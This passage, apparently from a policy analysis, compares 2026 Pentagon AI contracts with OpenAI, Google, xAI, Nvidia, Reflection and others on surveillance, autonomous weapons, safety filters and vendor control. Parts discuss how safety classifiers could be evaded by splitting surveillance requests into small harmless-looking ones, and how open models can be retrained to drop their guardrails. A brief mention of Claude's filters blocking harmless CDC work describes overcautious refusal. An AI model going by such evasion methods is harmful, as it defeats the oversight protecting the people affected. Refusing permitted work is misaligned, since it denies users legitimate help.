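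The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also leave room for the military to collect Americans' data and call it incidental. Laperruque gave the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military had acquired sensitive data on nearly a million Americans, but it could still say it was looking for foreigners. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the wording was a "get out of jail free card". OpenAI would also have to prove intent, which is harder than proving carelessness.

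The new text opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", and Tillipman thought it unclear whether this phrase limits the prohibition or reinforces it. She leaned towards a reading that leaves interpretation to the Pentagon. A decent argument against her reading is that the reference to purchased data would have almost no effect if the clause prohibited only illegal surveillance, since buying the data is generally legal. Courts usually prefer an interpretation that gives every part of a contract some effect.

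Carson also wondered why the sentence says "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" instead of "this limitation prohibits". The longer version may be weaker, but it puts the Pentagon's interpretation on record, which would make it harder for a later official to claim that purchased data had never been covered.

The clause protects fewer people than Anthropic's limit could have under either of the company's two descriptions of it. According to In Re Arkansas, "U.S. persons and nationals" includes citizens and green card holders but not undocumented immigrants or temporary visitors. A foreign student in Ohio would have no protection. An American living in Berlin might also have none, because the clause concerns "domestic" surveillance.

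### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services. This would add a limit beyond the laws cited in the contract, which do not stop the NSA from using a commercial AI model.

OpenAI quoted the other March additions but only paraphrased this one, using the word "affirmed", so the Pentagon may have given an assurance outside the contract. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said a real exclusion would appear in the contract and not in a tweet.

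OpenAI wrote in its post that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", while Altman wrote of "a follow-on modification to our contract", which would probably be easier to arrange. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place, so OpenAI did not present the exclusion as a permanent principle.

Laperruque considered the exclusion meaningful but asked how it would apply to a joint task force with NSA staff, or to a query that another Pentagon office ran at an intelligence agency's request. It is also unclear whether intelligence units within the armed services count as "agencies".

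Poulson pointed out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. The procurement record on HigherGov describes the work as "AI platform training" and gives a one-year term from October 2025. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict the exclusion. But it is close to the NSA. Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, once led both at the same time.

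### Does the contract freeze today's law?

Most of the clauses depend on existing rules, so the Pentagon or Congress could loosen them by changing those rules. OpenAI said this would not happen, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". That would be a valuable protection, especially against a change to Directive 3000.09.

The published text gives this claim little support. Directive 3000.09 is the only authority cited with a version date, and that date appears in the sentence about testing. The prohibition on directing autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon replaced the directive with a looser one, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 testing rules still applied, but it would have a much weaker argument that the 2023 standard of human judgment still applied.

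The years in the names of the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 don't specify a version. Congress has amended both laws, and OpenAI has never suggested that the contract revives the original versions. The March additions have no version dates either. Dating only one document could even hurt OpenAI's case, because it suggests the parties knew how to specify a version and chose not to do so elsewhere.

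*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) compared the text with 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and concluded that OpenAI's interpretation "appears to be incorrect". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, reached the same conclusion. It quoted an OpenAI executive as saying that the company had "intended" the contract to mean the law at the time of signing. OpenAI's intention would matter much more if the Pentagon had said that it intended the same thing.

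Tillipman was more cautious, because an unpublished clause could say that the listed laws apply "as in effect on" a certain date. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing any such clause.

### Safeguards outside the wording

OpenAI put at least as much weight on how it would supply the models as on the contract's wording. It would provide them only through the cloud, run its own safety stack, involve staff with security clearances and keep the right to terminate the contract.

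Cloud-only deployment means the models run in data centres and not on "edge devices" such as drones. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. That is true of a weapon that has to keep working when an enemy jams its communications, but a drone with a working connection could get its targets from a model in a data centre without any human involvement, as The Decoder and Astral Codex Ten pointed out. thezvi reported that Anthropic saw no value in the restriction because any such use would run in the cloud anyway. The restriction also does nothing to prevent surveillance, since analysts would process bulk data in a data centre. Its main benefit is probably that OpenAI's filters can run alongside the model.

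The safety stack could do more, provided OpenAI controls it. According to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), Altman told employees on 27 February that the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack and would not force the company to make a model do something it had refused.

A classifier on a classified network could catch an explicit request, such as one to compile files on protesters. It would have more trouble with a table of phone locations, which may not show whether the Pentagon bought the data, whether the phones belong to Americans or why the analyst wants to search it. An analyst could also split a surveillance project into small requests that each look harmless.

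Someone at OpenAI would need to see the classifier's alerts to detect a pattern of misuse. OpenAI said its system would let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respected its red lines, but it did not explain who would see the alerts or what they could report outside the network. The omission matters because Anthropic had a monitor on Claude Gov but could not see its scores. Fortune reported on 2 March that OpenAI would also rely partly on technical systems it still planned to build.

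According to Astral Codex Ten, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, suggested that the safety stack could block even lawful requests. If he is right, OpenAI could enforce stricter limits through software than those it has in writing. Tillipman (2026) argued in a law school paper that this control might constrain the Pentagon more than the clauses Anthropic wanted.

But OpenAI has not published contract language that guarantees this control. The Pentagon had proposed a model with "minimal refusal rates" in what both sides later called a draft. At a staff meeting on 3 March, Altman said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). His remark sounds more like a hope that the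 Pentagon would tolerate the safety stack than a description of a contractual right.

Cleared staff could notice things that software misses. The 27 February contract document provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, which run American operations in each region. Their job is to help officials set up and use the system, not to audit it. An engineer might spot misuse in a project they were working on, but the Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, so a small team would see very little of how those people used the model. Secrecy rules would also restrict what the engineers could tell colleagues without clearances.

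OpenAI said cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop" too. The lawyer Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted the Pentagon would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive work. The contract document's "System Oversight" section may answer some of these questions, but the government redacted all of it.

OpenAI said it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but this right is useful only if one of the other safeguards reveals a violation. OpenAI has not published the notice period or any terms letting the Pentagon fix a breach first. Since most of the terms follow the law, a lawful use that OpenAI disliked would usually not be a violation. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships say it may "narrow, suspend, or end a partnership" with a partner that persistently conflicts with its values, but a company policy does not bind the Pentagon.

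The government might also refuse to let a supplier leave. Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

### The backlash and OpenAI's reply

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash* quoted the letter's warning that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Some users boycotted ChatGPT, and Claude became the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said employees should assume that "OpenAI caved and framed it as not caving". Altman admitted that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic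 and sloppy".

Critics argued that none of the contract's limits ruled out anything lawful. A person familiar with the negotiations told The Verge, in an article copied by TechYes (2026), that the Pentagon still wanted to collect and analyse bulk data on Americans, and that OpenAI's deal was much softer than the one Anthropic wanted. The published February text supports the critics' argument, because each of its prohibitions refers to existing rules. The March sentence on purchased data is the main exception. EFF, a digital rights group, was unconvinced even by the amended deal and called its qualifiers "weasel words".

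OpenAI replied that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract made this explicit. That assurance helps only if both sides define the term the same way, and the Pentagon may not count analysing purchased data as mass surveillance.

Barak said the company was "not looking for loopholes". There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but the Pentagon's lawyers, not the company, would look for loopholes.

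Mulligan made a better argument, that people who distrusted the government's reading of laws and contracts had no reason to believe it would have honoured Anthropic's restrictions either. That is true of a government willing to break its agreements, but the wording still matters when officials act in good faith. If Pentagon lawyers honestly concluded that an autonomous weapon was legal and complied with department policy, OpenAI's published clause would allow the department to run it with OpenAI's model, while Anthropic's limit would have ruled out using Anthropic's.

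OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's, saying that other companies had weakened their technical safeguards and relied on usage policies. The District Court later found that Claude Gov had looser refusals and a passive monitor, which partly supports this claim. If OpenAI's safety stack works as described, its technical protection could well be stronger. But OpenAI's written limits were weaker, at least in February, because Anthropic's existing terms prohibited both uses outright.

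According to thezvi, Altman said that interpreting the law was not OpenAI's role, but also that the company would refuse unconstitutional orders whatever the Pentagon thought of them. These statements are hard to reconcile, because OpenAI would have to interpret the law to some extent to decide which orders were unconstitutional.

### Why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's text

Tillipman thought the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's approach because it left interpretation to the government and removed the risk that a supplier would disable a model during an operation. This explains the February text well, since Michael had objected to giving a company an "approval role" and the published clauses did not give OpenAI one.

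That explanation fits the March text less well. According to thezvi, the talks with Anthropic had broken down over commercially acquired data. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes a Pentagon complaint that Anthropic had wanted to stop it from using "any *PUBLIC* database". Yet within days the department agreed to restrict the use of purchased data in OpenAI's contract. Charlie Bullock, a legal commentator quoted by thezvi, said he was confused about why the Pentagon would accept this after punishing Anthropic for requesting something very similar.

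The exclusion of intelligence agencies may partly explain why the Pentagon agreed to the clause. These agencies use a lot of purchased data. If they could not use OpenAI's models anyway, the Pentagon gave up less by agreeing. By contrast, it had wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" everywhere, including in intelligence work. This explanation is an inference, as no Pentagon official has given it.

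Personal hostility probably mattered too. At OpenAI's staff meeting on 27 February, one of its national security officials said that Amodei had offended Pentagon leaders, partly through blog posts. A Pentagon official told Axios that Anthropic's leaders had "their own personal vendettas", and that the new language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". This remark also weakens the Pentagon's case, because if the department could agree to a surveillance clause with OpenAI over a weekend, such a clause was not inherently unworkable.

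OpenAI also had some bargaining power, because the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that the Pentagon had approached OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", but the two were not close to a deal. Four days later, the Pentagon had ordered the removal of Claude, its best classified model, and had strong reason not to lose OpenAI as well. Altman asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, including Anthropic.

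### xAI's agreement

xAI had signed before OpenAI. A defence official confirmed to Axios by 23 February that the company had agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems, and Axios reported that it had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. xAI did not respond to questions. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* added that officials considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude, which may be why the deal did not end the Pentagon's search for a replacement.

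None of the text of xAI's classified agreement is public. Engadget said it allows any purpose the Pentagon "deems" lawful, which would give the department the final say, but this is a journalist's paraphrase. The agreement may also contain conditions despite its "all lawful use" label. A State Department official applied the same label to OpenAI's contract, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI* (2026), and that contract has several conditions.

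Altman told his staff in March that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". He was guessing about a competitor, so this is weak evidence of what xAI signed. The xAI papers that The Intercept obtained have no "System Oversight" section like OpenAI's, but in September Biddle was still waiting for the government to release xAI's documents on classified networks.

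## April 2026: what Google agreed to

Google signed a deal with the Pentagon on Monday 27 April 2026, after xAI and OpenAI had signed theirs. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said Google signed at 4 p.m. A Pentagon official confirmed the deal, and a Google spokesperson said the company had amended its existing Pentagon contract. The amendment extended Google's Gemini models to classified networks. Pentagon staff were already using Gemini on unclassified systems, including GenAI.mil.

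Neither side has published the amendment. Most of what is known about its wording comes from The Information, a technology news site, which relied on one person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Other outlets repeated four terms from its report:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, which here include target selection. The sentence ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control".
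- Google gets no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request".

The evidence is strongest for the phrase "any lawful government purpose". People with knowledge of the deal gave the New York Times almost the same phrase, according to GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*. An official in Emil Michael's office confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner, which reported it in *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

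Google did not confirm the wording on surveillance and weapons, but its public statement was very similar, so the reported clause is probably genuine. The company said it remained committed to a "consensus" that AI "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". The no-veto clause and the duty to adjust filters have weaker support, since both seem to rest on The Information's source alone.

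### How the clauses work together

Contracts normally use "shall not" or "will not" for a promise not to do something, and breaking that promise is a breach. "Should not" only expresses what the parties think is proper. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote that the phrase "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. The words "is not intended for" add little because they describe the product, not what the customer may do with it.

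The sentence still has some value. It begins with "the parties agree", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026), so the Pentagon accepted the statement too. Google could point to this in a dispute with officials, and a court might use the sentence to interpret an ambiguous clause elsewhere in the contract. But on Bullock's reading, Google could not claim a breach if the Pentagon ignored the sentence.

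The sentence would be fairly loose even if it were binding. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" comes after both surveillance and weapons, so it could apply to both. On that reading, the Pentagon could carry out mass surveillance of Americans as long as someone supervised it properly. Anthropic's surveillance limit had no such exception.

The weapons limit depends largely on what counts as "appropriate" oversight. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, said that appropriate oversight doesn't necessarily require a person to be involved between identifying a target and firing, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google's wording goes further than Anthropic's weapons limit in one respect, because it mentions target selection. Anthropic's limit did not apply if an officer approved a strike on a target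 that the AI had chosen. Google's could arguably cover that case if the officer's review was too hasty to count as appropriate oversight.

The no-veto clause would weaken the sentence further. Even if Google persuaded a court that "should not" was binding, the company would still have no contractual right to stop a lawful operation. The clause does not cover illegal operations, but Google might never hear of one on a classified network. The clause also gives Michael what he had wanted from Anthropic, a supplier with no "approval role" in military decisions.

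Google could still have tried to block, through its software, uses that the contract allowed. If The Information's account is right, the contract largely settles such conflicts in the Pentagon's favour. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Bullock said that Google would have to remove any safeguard that prevented the government from doing something lawful.

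The wording could have a milder purpose, which is to give the customer a way to get filters fixed when they block harmless work, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. "Assist in adjusting" might also leave Google some say over how to make a change. But the reported wording has no exception for surveillance or weapons, and the government decides when to make a request.

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks Gemini to search purchased phone records for Americans who attended a protest, and a filter blocks the request. Pentagon lawyers conclude that the search is legal and ask Google to change the filter. Google could reply that the parties agreed the system "should not" be used for mass surveillance. The Pentagon could answer that this wording was not a promise, that Google has no veto, and that the contract requires the company to help change the filter.

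### "API access" on a closed network

A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was providing "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model, usually on the supplier's own servers, and receive the answers.

On a classified network this is much less likely. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, guesses in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that Google installs servers inside a government data centre that is not connected to Google's own. The military would then have API access, but Google would not see the requests.

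Google's earlier announcements fit this guess. In May 2025 Google Cloud said its "air-gapped" system, which runs without any outside connection, was authorised for Impact Level 6, and that customers could use Gemini there and at top secret level, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI has the same difficulty with its cloud deployment, but it says it will run its own classifiers and involve cleared staff. Google has not publicly described any equivalent.

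### Google's terms and OpenAI's

In the table below, Google's terms are as reported by The Information, citing an unnamed source. OpenAI's terms come from the contract excerpts and explanations that OpenAI published.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of use | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and safety protocols |
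| Surveillance | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance, possibly only where human oversight is lacking | "Shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including through purchased data |
| Weapons | "Should not" be used for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control | "Will not" independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
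| Control of filters | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" |
| Veto | No right to control or veto lawful operational decisions | No published clause grants or denies one |
| Exit | No terms reported | OpenAI says it can terminate if the Pentagon violates the contract; the clause is unpublished |

Google's and OpenAI's terms differ most in their wording on surveillance. OpenAI's March text has gaps, but it is written as a prohibition and covers purchased data. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google lacked even that.

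The OpenAI and Google contracts differ less on weapons than they appear to, because in practice both seem to leave the Pentagon free to build any autonomous weapon that the law and its own policy allow. OpenAI's clause is binding but only repeats rules the Pentagon already has to follow, while Google's wording doesn't depend on those rules but doesn't bind the Pentagon.

Control of the filters could matter more than either clause, because a filter can stop misuse that nobody outside the Pentagon would learn about. But OpenAI's advantage here depends on its own description of its contract. A right to terminate for violations would also be less useful to Google than to OpenAI, because the limits in Google's agreement are not obligations that the Pentagon could violate.

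Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that on the available evidence Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. That is the most natural reading, but the evidence is lopsided. OpenAI chose which of its clauses to publish, while Google's terms were leaked, and the leaker may have picked out the worst. OpenAI's unpublished text could also contain a no-veto clause. Bullock similarly warned that this text might undermine OpenAI's assurances.

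In mid-April, Google was apparently proposing to accept "all lawful uses" but rule out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the loop, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), which drew on reports by Reuters and CNBC. If those reports were accurate, Google accepted weaker terms over the next two weeks, because "human in the loop" is a stricter standard than "appropriate human oversight".

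Google was probably also in a weaker position than OpenAI had been in February. The Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude less urgently because it had already signed xAI and OpenAI. Some officials also distrusted Google, which had declined in 2018 to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. In a passage reproduced by Turner, the New York Times reported in March that officials feared Google might back out again. The no-veto clause and the duty to adjust filters would have reassured them, though nobody involved has said that this was why the Pentagon wanted those terms.

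### The staff letter

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees sent a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject the deal. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Organisers said DeepMind staff coordinated the letter and about two-fifths of signatories worked in Google's AI division, according to a Financial Times article published in The Irish Times as *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). An unnamed DeepMind researcher told Nolan that around a thousand people had signed by early May.

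The employees asked for much more than Anthropic had. They wanted Google to refuse all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Even a strict "shall not" in a contract is hard to enforce if the supplier cannot see what the customer does. But refusing all classified work would also have ruled out uses that few people object to, such as translation or defence against cyberattacks. Turner thought the letter drew the line in the wrong place, but he signed it because he preferred that line to having none.

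### Turner's objection

Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. After the news broke, he wrote on X that Google "can't veto usage", had promised to modify its filters on request and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He learned of the signing from a group chat and does not appear to have seen the contract, so his post criticizes the reported terms but does not independently confirm them.

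He had also written a 25-page alternative that would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the "untargeted profiling" of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. Turner chose the word "profiling" deliberately. He uses "surveillance" to mean collecting data and "profiling" to mean drawing conclusions from it, such as whether someone dislikes the government. A ban on untargeted profiling would therefore have applied even if the Pentagon argued that analysing data it already holds is not surveillance.

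Under Turner's plan, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, would have appointed a body to review contracts. Management could have overruled the body but would have had to disclose any overruling in a yearly report to AI staff. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner wrote that junior staff reviewed it but the senior staff never gave him an answer.

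Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. He thinks Google could then have walked away, and that a second large company joining Anthropic in refusing might have encouraged others to resist. This is plausible but hard to test. The Pentagon already had two other suppliers, and it had just shown how it would treat a company that refused.

Turner left on 9 June. That month, Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director was also leaving over the military contracts. Turner identified him as René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android security. Two more DeepMind employees, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military.

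The protest did not change the contract. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power since then, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise.

### The defence by Google's management

Google did not announce the deal to its staff. On the day of the signing, a routine internal newsletter included a note from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, supporting "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI". The note did not mention an agreement with the Pentagon, according to Transformer.

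Walker replied to the protest the next day in a memo saying that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments", the Financial Times reported in *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract*. He argued that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). This is a reason to work with the military in general, but it does not explain why Google had to accept these particular terms. Anthropic had also wanted to keep working with the Pentagon.

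In its public defence, Google listed uses such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance, and called its approach responsible because it followed "industry-standard practices and terms". Nothing in the reported contract limits the Pentagon to those uses. The claim about standard terms is partly right, since OpenAI and reportedly xAI had also accepted a broad lawful-use standard. But OpenAI had published a firmer surveillance clause eight weeks earlier, so Google's weaker wording was not simply the industry norm.

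The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over whether a binding contract should prohibit the use of AI for mass surveillance or for weapons without proper oversight. Google's "consensus" did not extend to that question, though the company and the Pentagon may well agree that AI should not be used in these ways.

Google has turned down some military work. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that it withdrew after an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. In October the company told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, EconoTimes reported.

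Such a review can work when a contract has a specific purpose, because the reviewers know what they are approving. They knew, for example, that the drone contest was about controlling swarms. A contract for "any lawful government purpose" gives them no specific use to assess, and the Pentagon can choose new uses later without asking Google. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was neither meaningful nor sufficient for deploying AI safely in classified settings.

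## May 2026: what the other companies accepted

xAI, OpenAI and Google had already made their deals by 1 May. The new names in the announcement were Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Nvidia, Reflection and Oracle, and Nvidia is the only one of the five whose terms the press has described in any detail. These companies also mostly supply something different from OpenAI and Google, which affects how much control an "any lawful use" clause takes away from them.

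### What each type of supplier can control

A company that hosts its own model has the most control because every request passes through software it runs. It can block or record requests and update its filters when it finds a new kind of misuse. OpenAI says it will do this for the Pentagon, "including running and updating classifiers". If such a company accepts an "any lawful use" clause, it gives up its right to object to lawful uses, but its filters may still be in place.

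A cloud provider runs the computers, storage and networks that a model needs. It can suspend an account or withdraw a service, but it normally has no reason to read a customer's prompts. If a provider closed a service because of one surveillance project, it might also shut down translation and maintenance software on the same machines. Under an "any lawful use" clause, it would have no contractual grounds for closing the service as long as the project was legal.

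Developers of open models let customers download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The customer can then run the model on its own machines and modify it (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). The developer cannot see the prompts, refuse a request or take the copy back. The model may still refuse some requests because of how the developer trained it, but the customer can retrain it to comply. The developer's only remaining control is the licence, the legal conditions attached to the download. A licence is hard to enforce against a customer whose activities are secret, and an "any lawful use" clause removes even this control.

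Suppose the Pentagon wants to put a model on a drone that chooses its own targets and works without a data connection. OpenAI could decline to install its model there, and it says it is not supplying models for such devices. A cloud provider could not cut off access to the model, because the drone would not be using the cloud. If the Pentagon already had the weights of an open model small enough to run on the drone, it could copy them over without telling the developer.

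### Microsoft and Amazon Web Services

Microsoft and AWS had worked with the military in classified environments for years. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) lists them as suppliers of infrastructure, not models. Finley and O'Brien could not determine whether the new agreements significantly changed either company's work for the government.

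The most detailed reporting on the May deals is a Bloomberg article, republished by ThePrint as *Tech firms including Microsoft & Amazon hand Pentagon more control* (2026). Microsoft declined to comment for it. Tim Barrett, an AWS spokesperson, said the company looked forward to "building AI solutions that help them accomplish their critical missions", and did not mention limits on those missions. Two Pentagon officials said the talks with AWS continued until late the night before the announcement, but did not say what was still being discussed.

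Bloomberg's article gives specific terms only for Nvidia. It says the new terms "substantially water down" some of the limits Anthropic had sought, but it gives no further detail to support this for Microsoft and AWS. The public evidence of what these two companies accepted is therefore little more than the phrase "lawful operational use" in the Pentagon's release.

Their agreements may also have little effect on other companies' models that run on their clouds. A developer can require a reseller to pass on its usage policy, as Anthropic did with Palantir, and a reseller cannot normally grant rights the developer has not given it. Microsoft or AWS could therefore accept "any lawful use" for its own services while another company's model on its cloud remained under stricter terms. The agreements would matter more if they covered the two companies' own AI tools, but neither the release nor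 AWS's statement makes clear whether they do.

### Nvidia

Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, a family of open models for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, according to TechSpot. A person familiar with the agreement told Bloomberg that Nvidia had promised not to impose any usage policy or model licence that would restrict the Pentagon beyond what US law and constitutional authority require. The person said the promise covered the development of autonomous weapons. Bloomberg concluded that the agreement gave the Pentagon "far greater license" than earlier AI deals.

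Nvidia's terms are the loosest reported for any of the eight companies. OpenAI's weapons clause refers to Pentagon policy, so violating Directive 3000.09 could also breach OpenAI's contract. Nvidia's terms, as reported, mention only the law and the Constitution. The Pentagon would still have to follow its directive unless it changed or waived it, but Nvidia would have no grounds to object under its contract if the Pentagon ignored it.

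It is unclear what "development" of autonomous weapons covers. The Pentagon might use Nemotron to write and test a weapon's software, or install the model in the weapon itself. No usage policy or licence prevents either, so the Pentagon could presumably do both.

The same person said the Pentagon's use of Nvidia's models would be consistent with Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights under the law. The Pentagon has to respect those rights anyway. The clause would probably not stop it from analysing legally bought location data, which was the main use Anthropic wanted to exclude. Bloomberg noted that the commitment had no clear provision for monitoring.

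All of this comes from one anonymous person, and Nvidia did not immediately comment. But the account is more credible because the person quoted Nvidia as agreeing to provide "full and effective use of their capabilities in support of Department missions", the same words the Department of War used in its release to describe what American model developers do for the military. "Their" is an odd word for a contract with a single company, so the phrase may come from a template that the Pentagon offered to several suppliers, in which case other agreements may contain it too. The person could also have borrowed the phrase from the release.

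Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source". He has a point about reliability, because the military can inspect an open model for flaws and test it thoroughly before depending on it. But inspecting the model does not show outsiders how the Pentagon is using its own copy.

Nvidia also sells the chips that most AI runs on. According to Biddle, The New York Times reported in August on fully autonomous drones guided by software running on Nvidia chips. Biddle does not link the drones to Nemotron. Even if Nvidia had kept a usage policy for its models, it would not have stopped other companies' software from using its chips this way.

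### Reflection

When the Pentagon made its announcement on 1 May, Reflection had no released model to put on a classified network. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded the company in March 2024. It unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October.

Reflection AI has not published any terms, and its news page lists the Pentagon deal only as a link to a press article. The spokeswoman who called the deal a "shared understanding" also said it set a precedent for how AI companies could work across the government, but she did not say what the understanding allowed. Reflection had no finished product, so there may have been little to put in a contract.

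In July Warren asked Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, a company with no public model, and what criteria it had used. She also asked whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. The president's son is a partner and investor in 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm that backs Reflection, according to PYMNTS. He could therefore profit if federal work made the company more valuable. That is a good reason to ask how the Pentagon made its choice, but Warren's letter offers no evidence that he influenced it.

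There is also an innocent explanation. Emil Michael had made open models a priority because he wanted an "American alternative" to the Chinese ones that developers worldwide were adopting, and few American companies were trying to build large open models. Reflection had raised $2 billion the previous October, and Nvidia was among its backers. Another agency was also willing to commit early. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported on 22 May that Reflection would supply models to the Energy Department's national laboratories. Officials may also have seen early versions that the public had not.

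This explains the Pentagon's interest in Reflection better than the timing. The Pentagon could have waited for a model, tested it and then signed. Announcing the deal early let the Pentagon name another supplier during its dispute with Anthropic, and gave Reflection a prestigious customer before it had a product.

Beam is a serious model, though not a leading one. It has about 500 billion parameters (weights), and in Reflection's own tests it scored about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from July. GLM-5.2's developer had already replaced it with a newer version in August.

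Alongside Beam's weights, Reflection released recipes for customising the model and tools for measuring how customisation changes its abilities and safety guardrails (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). The Pentagon could use these tools to check whether extra training had accidentally weakened a guardrail, or just as easily to confirm that training meant to remove one had worked.

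Anyone can now download Beam, so the Pentagon may no longer need an agreement to obtain it. An agreement could still provide technical support, a custom version or a looser licence than the public one. It is not publicly known whether Reflection has promised any of these.

### SpaceX and Oracle

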